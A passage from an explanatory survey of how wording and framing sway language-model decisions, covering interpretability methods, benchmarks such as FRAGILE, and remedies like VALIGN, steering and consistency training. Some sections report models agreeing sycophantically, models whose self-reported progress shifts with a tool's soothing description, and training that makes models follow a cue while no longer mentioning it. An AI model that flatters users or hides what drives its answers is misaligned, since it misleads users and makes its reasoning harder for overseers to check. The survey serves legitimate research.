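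In some runs, the models could also use a tool that was described as clearing "accumulated state" and relieving "processing strain" but had no effect on the task. In other runs, they had a neutrally described tool that checked the system's status. The table shows the average change in the rating from the action that used the tool to the next one.

| Model | Soothing tool | Neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
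| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Szeider concludes that all four models failed the test, but the evidence for GPT-5.1 is weak because the difference between its two tools could easily be due to chance. The models also chose when to use each tool. If they tended to use the soothing one when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings might have fallen anyway. The neutral tool only partly controls for this, because the models may have used the two tools at different moments.

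The lower ratings may also have been reasonable. The soothing description claims that the tool resets the model's internal state, which goes beyond restating the same facts in kinder words. The model can't easily check this claim, and if it accepts it, a lower rating is consistent with what it has read. The phrase "half full" can also carry information, but the information in the soothing description is false.

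Another version of the experiment addresses part of this objection. Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding and to ignore language about strain. Every submission failed, as before, but Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the soothing tool. Claude never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison. Gemini's and Grok's ratings were therefore unreliable evidence of progress even when they were supposed to measure only progress.

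Szeider offers two explanations for the ratings. The models may have written what fits a story about relief without any relevant internal change, or the description may have changed their internal processing and the ratings reflected that. The second would resemble a placebo, which can reduce pain although it contains no drug. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations. A probe for the reported state might help, but researchers would first have to show that it doesn't respond to words such as "strain" and "equilibrium".

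## Where in the network does framing reach the decision?

A model computes its answer from the activation at the last position in the text, so a frame that changes the answer must affect that activation at some layer. Probes can't show where this happens, because they may detect information the model never uses. Researchers have tried to locate the effect by swapping activations between runs and by reading intermediate layers as though they were the last one.

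### Following an answer through the layers

An activation swap needs two prompts that differ in one chosen respect. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), one prompt says that a linguist will see a student, then begins a passive version of the same sentence: "the student will be seen by the". The other prompt is identical except that it mentions an actor. The model should complete them with "linguist" and "actor". The swap follows the standard procedure, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) sets out:

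1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the "actor" prompt again, but at one layer and one position, replace the activation with the saved one from the "linguist" prompt.
3. Let the later layers run as usual, and compare the result with the original "actor" run.

If the probability of "linguist" rises from 2% to 90%, the replaced activation carried most of the information that separates the two answers. Repeating the swap at other layers and positions shows where that information is. In OLMo-2-13B, an open model, the swap worked at the subject word in early layers and at the final position in late layers, so the information had moved from the subject word to the final position between those layers.

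Swapping the activation at the final position after the last layer always transfers the next word, because the model chooses the word from that activation alone. The useful finding is how much earlier a swap starts to work. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that the result also depends on which prompts the researcher pairs, how much of the activation they replace and how they measure the effect.

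The *logit lens* doesn't require a second prompt. After the last layer, the model multiplies its activation h by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, called a logit:

scores = W · h.

The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it skipped the remaining layers. The table shows invented scores for a 28-layer model that chooses A with the original wording and B after a rewording.

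| Layer | Original prompt: A, B | Reworded prompt: A, B | Change in A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 28 | 5.0, 3.0 | 4.0, 4.5 | −2.5 |

A zero in the last column, as at layer 8, doesn't prove that the rewording has had no effect yet. Training fits W to the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the difference in a form that W doesn't pick up.

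### Asking for the right options or the wrong ones

*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used swaps to study two ways of asking a multiple-choice question. The model had to pick out the correct options under one instruction and the wrong ones under the other. The question and its four options stayed the same, so a consistent model should end up with the same correct option either way.

They added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt and swapped the activations at that token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations for the two instructions overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers and became harder to tell apart again near the end. GLM-4-9B showed a similar pattern. They then made the swaps at layers 11 to 20 of Qwen's 28 and layers 21 to 40 of GLM's 40. Because the GLM swap covered the whole second half of the network, it is less informative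 about the middle layers.

The table shows the results before and after the swap. Agreement is the number of questions that a model answered correctly under both instructions, divided by the number it answered correctly under at least one.

| Model and questions | Accuracy when asked for correct options | Accuracy when asked for wrong options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
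| Qwen, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, general | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

The swap changed some answers, so the activation at the added token affects the model's behavior. Both accuracies rose in every row, though most of the gains are only a few points. A simple transfer of the frame would not produce this pattern. If the activation carried only the instruction, a model asked for correct options should behave after the swap as if asked for wrong ones, and the two accuracies would roughly trade places.

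The swap may help because the activation also carries a tentative answer, which gives the model a second answer to draw on. Voting across the two original prompts had a similar benefit. On the medical questions, Qwen scored 80.2% with voting, almost the same as its better result after a swap, and GLM scored 78.9%, higher than either of its swapped results. Voting across the two swapped versions did better still, at 81.6% for Qwen and 79.5% for GLM, so having a second answer may not explain all of the swap's benefit.

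Gao and colleagues ran several controls. Replacing the activation with zeros or with a randomly chosen one changed the responses much more than the swap did, while swapping the ordinary last token of the prompt changed them very little. The effect therefore depends on what the activation contains and on the added token. They had also written two phrasings of each instruction, so a further control could swap activations between phrasings of the *same* instruction. If this raised accuracy just as much, the difference between the instructions couldn't explain the original gain.

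Even a clean result would be weak evidence about the kind of framing in the disease problem. The instructions change the model's task, while the question describes the situation in the same words throughout. A model has to distinguish "pick the correct options" from "pick the wrong options" to follow them, so the separation in the middle layers is a sign of competence. The model has no comparable need to treat "200 saved" and "400 die" differently.

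### Flips beyond paraphrase

Hwang and colleagues changed the descriptions themselves. Their FRAGILE benchmark contains 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They used language models to rewrite these scenarios in three ways:

- *Value-tinted* rewrites retell the scenario in a way that reflects a particular value, such as security.
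- *Temporal* rewrites describe one option in terms of its immediate consequences and the other in terms of its long-term ones.
- *Vivid* rewrites make one option more concrete and dramatic.

The table shows how often each rewrite changed the decision, with the flip rate for plain paraphrases in brackets.

| Rewrite | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
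| Temporal | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-tinted rewrites flipped 15 to 26 percentage points more decisions than paraphrases did, and temporal rewrites flipped 7 to 18 points more. Vivid rewrites flipped no more decisions than paraphrases on average, and slightly fewer for Llama and Mistral. The paper's headline flip rate of 28.6% is the overall rate for Llama alone, while the rates for Mistral and Qwen are 21.9% and 32.3%. These rates are all before subtracting the paraphrase rate.

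The conference abstract *FRAGILE* reports that the flips consistently follow the frame's intended direction, but the design guarantees this. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which of two options a model preferred, then wrote each frame to favour the other, so any flip, even one due to chance, had to go in the intended direction.

### Is a harmful ideology just a contested idea?

The comparison with paraphrases is fair only if the rewrites keep the facts. The earlier rewrite of "harmful ideology" as "a contested idea" leaves out the harm. Someone deciding whether to remove the post would need to know that, so a model that became less willing to censor the post would be responding sensibly to the new text.

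Another rewrite adds a fact. In the original scenario, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that could end human civilization. In the value-tinted version, the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out alternatives that the original leaves open. The case for killing a child is much stronger if there are no alternatives. Hwang and colleagues present this rewrite as an example that received the maximum quality score.

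The temporal rewrites have a similar problem. One rewrite changes the option of funding a community's "immediate needs" to funding its "enduring needs", which may call for different spending. Timing matters even more in medical triage, where urgency is a good reason to treat one patient before another. The temporal rewrites had their largest effect in triage, flipping 78.8% of Llama's decisions, compared with 42.2% for paraphrases.

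Hwang and colleagues checked whether the rewrites preserved the facts. An automated judge gave the value-tinted ones an average of 4.4 out of 5, and human raters gave a sample 4.5. But under the judge's scoring guide, shifts of emphasis did not count as factual changes, and a rewrite could pass with a score of 3, which allowed for one or two added or missing details. So it is unclear how much of the gap between the rewrites and the paraphrases comes from framing and how much from changed facts.

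### Do frames act only in the last layers?

Hwang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the same three models. At each layer, they measured how much a rewrite changed the lead of the option the model originally preferred, as in the last column of the invented example. They compared scenarios where the decision flipped with those where it did not. The difference between the two groups was close to zero in the early and middle layers and grew sharply in the last few. Value-tinted rewrites were a partial exception, since small differences appeared from the middle layers onward.

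They suggest that framing leaves the model's intermediate representations unchanged and acts only in the final stages. The logit lens can't establish this. Flipped and unflipped decisions have different answers by definition, so a difference has to appear by the last layer. Its absence earlier may mean only that the information isn't yet in a format that W can decode. VALIGN, the remedy that Hwang and colleagues propose, also changes activations about two thirds of the way through the network, which would make little sense if framing had no effect until the end.

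Some of the details are also hard to interpret. A flip should reduce the original option's lead whether the change in probability is large or small, but in Llama and Qwen, the measure often moved in opposite directions for large and small flips under temporal framing.

The researchers also looked at which words scored high through the lens. With temporal rewrites, "immediate" and "instantly" scored high in Mistral, which they interpret as a sense of urgency. However, these rewrites often contained phrases such as "immediately" and "right now", so the model may have been carrying forward words from the prompt. With vivid rewrites, "tie" and "tied" scored high in Llama, which they interpret as ambivalence, but the prompt listed "tie" as a permitted answer. Value-tinted rewrites caused the most flips, but the only high-scoring items were word fragments with no clear theme.

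The layer analysis covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had to answer with a single token. The three frames ranked in the same order by flip rate in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but outside researchers can't inspect those models' activations. A reasoning model could behave quite differently, because a frame could affect its decision through the text it writes before answering.

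### A worried user and a patient report

Framing can affect how a model responds to a person in conversations where the model has no fixed set of options. For *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 prompts about mild distress and put each into six forms. In the basic form of one prompt, a user feels "emotionally unsettled" and isn't sure what to make of it. The documentation form is a note about a patient who reports emotional uncertainty and subtle distress.

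The study tested seven open models with up to about 9 billion parameters and classified their replies as restrained or more interpretive. An interpretive reply goes beyond what the user said, for example by suggesting an underlying psychological problem. In Gemma-9B, the share of interpretive replies rose from 35% with the basic prompts to 96% with the documentation prompts.

Some of this difference is reasonable. A clinical note suggests that the writer is a professional who may want an interpretation. Another version adds that the user is worried about their relationships and daily functioning, which is new information about the user's state of mind.

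Bedoui and colleagues trained probes to predict the type of reply from activations, using five of the forms, and tested them on the sixth. The probes' balanced accuracy was 0.73 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the prompts scored 0.89 to 0.94. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the probes, because the word classifier seems to have been trained on examples of all six forms. Still, it shows that much of the information needed to predict the type of reply was available from the wording.

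A bigger limitation is that the researchers took the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had written it. The probes could therefore have detected features of the reply itself, such as clinical vocabulary. They can't show that the frame influenced an internal decision before the model began to write.

In a steering experiment, Bedoui and colleagues subtracted the direction that distinguished interpretive replies from restrained ones from the models' activations. At moderate strengths, this reduced interpretive replies in several models, most clearly in Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without making many more replies disengaged. At higher strengths, the effect partly reversed in several models, and some models responded little at any strength. The experiment shows that changing activations along this direction can change the style of reply, but it doesn't show that documentation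 prompts produce interpretive replies through that direction.

### Strict fathers and nurturing parents

Political framing often works by suggesting a whole way of thinking about authority. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) looked for two such ways of thinking described by the linguist George Lakoff: "strict father", which treats authorities as disciplinarians, and "nurturing parent", which treats them as carers.

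They gave Llama-3-8B a sentence beginning "In the 'strict father' frame, misbehavior is met with", which it completed with "punishment". With "nurturing parent", the completion was "empathy". They then replaced the frame's name with random noise, which made the output incomprehensible, and restored one saved activation at a time. The right word came back when they restored the activation at the last token of the name in early layers, or at the final position in later layers. The information thus moves from the name to the final position, as in the linguist example. Because the prompt names the frame and has the model complete a statement about it, the experiment traces how the model recalls a fact about the frame, not how a story told in that frame would influence a decision.

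Asghari and Nenno also trained a probe to recognize stories that evoked each frame, using activations from layer 17 of the model's 32. The probe could use only one of the 4,096 numbers in each activation. On stories held back for testing, its F1 score was 0.81 for "strict father" and 0.88 for "nurturing parent". F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of relevant stories detected, and its maximum is 1.

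Each group had only about 39 stories, and the researchers held back a fifth of all the stories for testing, so each test used about 16. They had removed the words "strict" and "nurturing" from the texts, but every "strict father" story still contained "father", and "discipline" was also common. They acknowledge that the probe may have detected a narrower idea, such as punishment or care.

### Are the frame and the content stored separately?

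*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this question. Shi asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about the same kinds of action in two ways. One type of question cited a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable, and the other asked the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. Shi found one direction that tracked the type of question and another that tracked whether the correct answer was "acceptable". The two directions were almost uncorrelated, and were clearest between 34% and 47% of the way through the network.

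The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Shi balanced the data so that both types of question had equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Two probes that each predict their own label well will then have nearly uncorrelated scores, even if the model doesn't store the two properties separately. The second direction also tracks the benchmark's answer, which Qwen matched on only 61% of the questions.

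The probe for question type also depended heavily on familiar phrasing. It was perfect on new questions that used the training templates, but got only 19 of 32 right when the wording was unfamiliar, where guessing would get about 16. Keyword matching got 24. A probe that had found a general representation of the frame should have done better.

Shi's interventions are also evidence against a clean separation, because a direction that supposedly represents only the frame also affected the verdict. Adding the question-type direction to Qwen's activations made it more likely to judge actions acceptable, and the effect was about 2.3 times that of a random direction. Removing both directions had almost no selective effect, which suggests either that the model stores the same information elsewhere or that it doesn't normally rely on these directions.

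*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separated what a request seeks from how it is presented, and found that the two kinds of information were concentrated at different depths in the network. This is compatible with separate storage but doesn't prove it, because information that is easiest to read at one layer may still be mixed with other information there.

These experiments show that models' activations reflect a prompt's wording, and that changing activations can change answers. They do not show that the facts are in one part of an activation and the frame in another. To show that, researchers would have to change how a model represents one without changing how it represents the other.

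A study of computer code comes closer to this standard. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found activations that represent a model's next sub-goal in a programming task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they transplanted one of these activations into a task in a different programming language, the model carried out the same operation, even though the new language expresses it differently.

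The disease problem allows a similar test. Suppose that under the sure program, 400 of 600 people will die in the loss prompt, and 450 will be saved in the gain prompt. If a model stores the outcome separately from the frame, transplanting the part of the activation that stores the outcome from the gain prompt into the loss prompt should make the model answer that 150 people will die. Transplanting the part that stores the frame should leave the answer at 400 deaths but make the model more willing to choose the sure program.

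## Can models be made less sensitive to framing, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to make models less sensitive to framing by changing the prompt, the training, or the activations while the model runs. A lower flip rate doesn't prove that a remedy works, because the remedy may also make the model miss changes in the facts. Few of the studies checked for this.

### Considering the opposite wording

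Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, propose a prompting method that aims to reduce social bias and make it less dependent on wording. It calls the model four times for each question:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, for example by asking who is worse at something instead of who is better.
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently.
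4. It revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

One test used BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios about people from different social groups. Lim and colleagues used scenarios that don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". They subtracted the bias score for negatively worded questions from the score for positively worded ones. A result of zero means the wording made no difference to the measured bias.

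Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the size of this difference by 92% on average, and the bias itself by 93%. Much of the improvement may come from letting the model revise its answer. For questions about race, the difference in Llama-3.1-8B was −6.0 originally, −1.0 when the model only revised its answer, and −0.8 with the full procedure. The opposite wording helped more with questions about disability, where the figures were −12.3, 2.1 and 0.2.

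A model that always answered "Unknown" would get a perfect score on these scenarios. BBQ also has versions that include a clue to the right answer, which would test whether a model using DeFrame still responds to the facts. DeFrame also needs four model calls where an ordinary answer needs one.

### Telling a model to be objective

A single instruction would take much less work. Hwang and colleagues tested several instructions on FRAGILE, their collection of reworded dilemmas, legal cases and triage decisions. The table shows how often the decision changed, averaged over the three kinds of rewrite.

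| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Be objective | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Rely on values, placed before the question | 29.0% | 24.0% | 26.9% |
| Rely on values, placed after the question | 29.6% | 23.9% | 29.3% |
| Rely on values, placed in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |

Telling the models to be objective made them much less consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect, raising Qwen's flip rate to 58.3%. These are small conversational models, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence that reasoning models are sometimes less sensitive to wording.

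The instructions may have made the models more erratic rather than more responsive to frames. A model that chose at random between two options each time would flip in 50% of cases. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts often changed the answers to the original scenarios too. Measuring the flip rate for plain paraphrases under the same instructions would help separate the two explanations.

The instruction to rely on values worked best in the system prompt. Even there, it barely helped Mistral.

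### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt that contains an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this method partly to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. For example, a plain prompt might ask "What is 2 + 2?" and offer 4 and 5 as options, while the version with the cue adds that the user likes the answer 5.

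One method, which other researchers had introduced earlier, matches the model's outputs. The model first answers the plain prompt, and training then makes that answer y more likely after the prompt with the cue. Training minimizes

output loss = −log p(y | prompt with cue).

If the model gives y a probability of 0.2 after the cue, the loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

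The other method, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches activations. Let h be an activation for the prompt with the cue, and h₀ the matching activation for the plain prompt in the original model. The loss is

activation loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖².

The average covers all layers and the positions of the final words that the two prompts share. If h is (2, 4) and h₀ is (2, 1), the squared distance is 9, and training pushes it toward zero.

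The researchers checked the idea behind the second method by replacing all the prompt activations in Gemma 2 2B with those from the plain prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing them at only one layer raised the figure to 65%, so the cue seems to affect the answer through several layers.

The next table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer after training. The figures in brackets are accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, without any cues.

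| Model | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

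Both methods improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini started from a much higher level and improved less, and its gain from activation matching could be due to chance. The loss of general knowledge was small. Activation matching reduced accuracy by about 2.5 points in Gemini and the smallest Gemma, while most of the other models did slightly better than before.

The two methods also changed the models differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, even though the answers became more consistent. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer with and without a cue while still representing the two prompts differently.

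### When consistency makes things worse

Consistency training copies whatever the model does with the plain prompt, so it can spread bad behaviour as well as good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied both methods to models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Activation matching raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points and increased it in 18 of 20 runs. Output matching raised it by an average of 10.0 points, but the results varied a lot, and sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs. Africa and Mani explain that their models' plain answers were often already sycophantic, whereas Irpan and colleagues had started with ordinary models whose plain answers were usually fine.

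Another risk is that a model stops mentioning a cue but continues to follow it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with output matching. In cases where adding a cue switched the answer to the one it suggested, the models were much less likely to mention the cue after training. The plain answers never mention a cue, so copying them trains the model not to mention it. This makes the cue's influence harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

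Their alternative, rate matching, trains only the choice and leaves the rest of the response free. The researchers sample many responses and measure how often the model picks the suggested answer with the cue (p) and without it (q). Each response to the prompt with the cue then earns the reward

−(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and q is 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and resisting it earns 0.14. As p approaches q, both rewards shrink towards zero.

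Rate matching made the models less likely to follow kinds of cue they had not seen in training. The reduction was about as large as with output matching in Llama, and larger in GPT-OSS. Rate matching mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue, although GPT-OSS mentioned the kind of cue used in training less often. The method needed only 64 training questions, but the researchers sampled 128 responses to each version of every question.

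Rate matching would also suit the disease problem, which has no plain version. If a model picks the sure program 90% of the time under the gain wording and 30% under the loss wording, researchers could use the average, 60%, as the target for both. Imran and colleagues describe this option, but their experiments always used a plain prompt as the target. Matching the average would make the model consistent, but there is no reason to think 60% is the right rate.

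None of these experiments changed a relevant fact to test whether the trained models still responded to it. In one of Irpan and colleagues' examples, the cue is the answer a maths expert usually gives. That is useful evidence when a model can't solve the problem itself, but a model trained to disregard such cues might ignore it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may learn to ignore too much. Ordinary MMLU questions can't reveal this because they contain no extra information that the model should use. A better test would add a correct and relevant hint.

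### Separating claims from facts in the training data

A more ambitious idea is to change how a model learns from text. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Yoshua Bengio, 2025) proposes marking verified facts differently from people's claims. The system, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, would then learn to predict what is true as well as what people say.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the proposal. If someone writes that red is the best colour, the training data records that this person said so, which is true whether or not red is best. The system treats the truth of the claim itself as a hidden variable and estimates its probability. It should learn to explain why people make claims instead of imitating what they say.

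This might help with some forms of emphasis framing. For the FRAGILE rewrite about "a contested idea", such a system could record that the writer called the idea contested and separately estimate whether it is harmful.

It would help less with the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" can both be verified facts, so marking them as facts doesn't make a model treat them alike when it chooses a program. The paper also acknowledges that the system isn't guaranteed to converge on the moral truth, even if there is one.

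The approach is still a proposal. In a summary of an interview with Bengio, Wiblin describes two tracks of planned experiments at LawZero, which is developing the system, and notes that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive. A useful early experiment would be to train two small models on the same texts, one with the markings and one without, and compare their flip rates and their responses to changed facts.

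### Adding one direction and removing others

Hwang and colleagues' own remedy, VALIGN, changes activations while the model runs. It also adds a system prompt with instructions for the model to step back from how the situation is presented and let its core values guide its judgment.

The method needs two kinds of direction. To find the *value direction*, w, the researchers ask the model what criteria or values it uses to make decisions, and process the resulting activation to remove differences of style. To find the *frame-sensitive directions*, they use only the temporal and vivid rewrites, and subtract the activation for each original scenario from the activation for its rewritten version. They then keep the four directions, v₁ to v₄, that capture most of the variation in these differences.

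At a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, VALIGN changes the activation h at the last token to

h′ = h + αw − Σ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ.

The number α sets how strongly to push along the value direction, and the sum removes whatever then lies along the frame-sensitive directions.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and there is one frame-sensitive direction, v = (0, 1). Let w = (0.8, 0.6) and α = 5, so αw = (4, 3). The table shows the activations for an original scenario and a vivid rewrite through the two steps.

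| | Original | Vivid rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, h | (3, 2) | (3, 6) |
| After adding αw | (7, 5) | (7, 9) |
| After removing the part along v | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |

The two activations differed only along v, so they end up the same. Part of the push along the value direction disappears too, because w partly overlaps with v. In a real model, the frame could still affect the answer, because VALIGN leaves the activations at earlier words unchanged and later layers can use them.

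VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. In Qwen, the instruction to rely on values alone had lowered the rate nearly as much, to 22.0%. In Llama-3.1-70B, VALIGN reduced the flip rate from 86.1% to 38.2%, but we can't put much weight on this improvement until we know why the starting rate was so much higher than in the smaller Llama.

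The next table shows what happened to Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate when the researchers left out one part of VALIGN at a time.

| | Value-tinted rewrites | Temporal rewrites | Vivid rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Full VALIGN | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Without the system prompt | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| Without adding the value direction | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
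| Without removing frame-sensitive directions | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |

Adding the value direction helped only with the value-tinted rewrites. VALIGN did slightly better without it on the temporal and vivid rewrites. Removing the frame-sensitive directions was essential for those two kinds, but perhaps mainly because it undid harm from the value direction. Without the system prompt, changing the activations made the model flip more often on these rewrites than it did with no remedy.

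Injecting random noise into Qwen also lowered its flip rate on temporal rewrites, from 37.9% to 26.7%, compared with 19.5% under VALIGN. The noise was not a useful remedy, because it raised Qwen's flip rate on the other two kinds of rewrite. But its effect on temporal rewrites shows that fewer flips on one kind of rewrite don't prove that a method has found and removed the frame.

### Turning sensitivity up or down

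Some applications may need a model that responds more to context. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need to follow rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to consider relationships or emotions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on moral dilemmas with variants that add consequences, vivid suffering or a personal relationship, and used steering to make the model more or less responsive to these additions.

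For each type of variant, they subtracted the activation for the original dilemma from the activation for the variant. They averaged these differences to get a direction s, giving more weight to dilemmas where the variant had made the model more willing to break a moral rule. While the model read a variant, they changed its activation from h to h + αs and rescaled the result to the length of h.

Positive values of α made the model more willing to break the rule, and negative values made it less willing. At α = −5, the average effect of the variants reversed, so the model was less likely to break the rule in them than in the original dilemmas. Steering reduced scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by about 1 to 3 points. The experiment used one model and 32 test dilemmas.

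It is less clear that steering changed the model's sensitivity to context, because in the main test Sauter and Schirmer steered the model on the variants but not on the originals. Suppose a model would kill a gang's leader in 30% of runs in the original, where the hostages are strangers, and in 40% in the variant, where they are family. If steering reduces the variant's figure to 30%, the gap closes. But if the same steering would also reduce the original's figure to 20%, the model has only become more reluctant to kill, and who the hostages are matters as much as before. Steering both versions would distinguish these possibilities.

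Unlike the tests of the other remedies, this one changed a fact, namely who the hostages are. Removing the model's response to that change could make the model over-invariant. But the experiment didn't include morally irrelevant changes as a control, so it can't show whether steering separates relevant facts from wording.

### Urgency can be a fact

The danger of removing relevant information is clearest in medical triage, where some patients really do need care more urgently than others. VALIGN's system prompt tells the model to step back from a situation's "urgency, vividness, or emotional pull", and VALIGN derives its frame-sensitive directions partly from phrases such as "right now". In the two-number example, if the model represented a patient's real urgency along v, VALIGN would erase that information as well as the frame.

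Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy on two sets of questions with known answers, but did not change the facts directly. On the triage questions, VALIGN slightly improved accuracy over the same rewrites without it. Accuracy was still only 46% to 54%, about what a model would get by guessing between two patients. Since the models could hardly identify the right patient even without VALIGN, this result can't show whether VALIGN removes information about urgency.

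The other questions concern conflicts between social roles, such as a duty at work and a duty to a friend. VALIGN increased Qwen's accuracy by 1 to 17 points, depending on the kind of rewrite, but reduced Llama's by 5 to 14. Mistral's accuracy on value-tinted rewrites fell by 19 points to 42%, which is worse than guessing. More consistent decisions can therefore be less accurate. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the value direction may conflict with the obligations that determine the correct answer.

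A direct test of a remedy would edit the same triage case in two ways. One edit would change "treat the patient" to "treat the patient right now", without altering anyone's condition. The other would shorten the time the patient could survive without treatment from several hours to a few minutes. A good remedy would reduce the effect of the first edit and preserve the effect of the second. Chun and Elkins's loan cases, which have explicit rules, could serve the same purpose.

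Researchers could also use both kinds of edit to choose which directions to remove. VALIGN identifies directions along which activations change with the wording, but doesn't test whether they also change with the facts. Removing only directions that score low on Dasgupta and colleagues' ratio, and so mostly reflect wording, should make a remedy less likely to erase information about a real emergency along with the urgent language.

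## Is framing invariance a reasonable goal for alignment?

Before choosing a remedy for framing effects, developers have to decide what should stay the same when only the description changes.

Suppose two women ask a model for advice about their fathers. One is thinking of "putting Dad in a home", and the other of "moving Dad somewhere with nurses". The fathers' health, their wishes and the costs are identical. A developer could want any of three things:

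- **The same picture of the facts.** The model would say the same about how much care each father needs and what it would cost.
- **The same verdict.** It would recommend the move to both women or to neither.
- **The same reply.** Its answers would also match in tone and detail.

A model can achieve one of these without the others. It could understand both fathers' needs equally well and still give different advice, or give the same advice while representing the two cases differently. In one of the models Irpan and colleagues trained, training made the answers more consistent but moved the activations further apart.

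The easiest goal to defend is that a model should form the same picture of the facts however they are described, because a father's need for nursing doesn't depend on his daughter's choice of words. The phrase "putting Dad in a home" may suggest that she feels guilty, but the model can add that to its picture without changing anything else. Requiring the same reply is the hardest goal to defend, since it would stop the model from reassuring the daughter when she sounds guilty. Most of the disagreement is about whether the model should reach the same verdict.

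### Why should the verdict stay the same?

Invariance means that a choice should depend on the available options, not on how they are described. Tversky and Kahneman called it "normatively indispensable" in 1986, meaning that no good theory of how people *should* choose can do without it (quoted in José Luis Bermúdez, *Rational framing effects*, 2022). The economist Kenneth Arrow had made a similar point in 1982, using the logicians' term *extensionality*. If a person cares only about what happens to the 600 people in the disease problem, two descriptions of the same outcome can't give them different reasons to act.

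This argument supports requiring a model to reach the same verdict whichever version it reads. It also supports requiring the same understanding of the facts, since a model that misreads one version may choose differently as a result. It does not apply to tone. The argument assumes that the wording gives the decision-maker no relevant information, which information leakage can make false.

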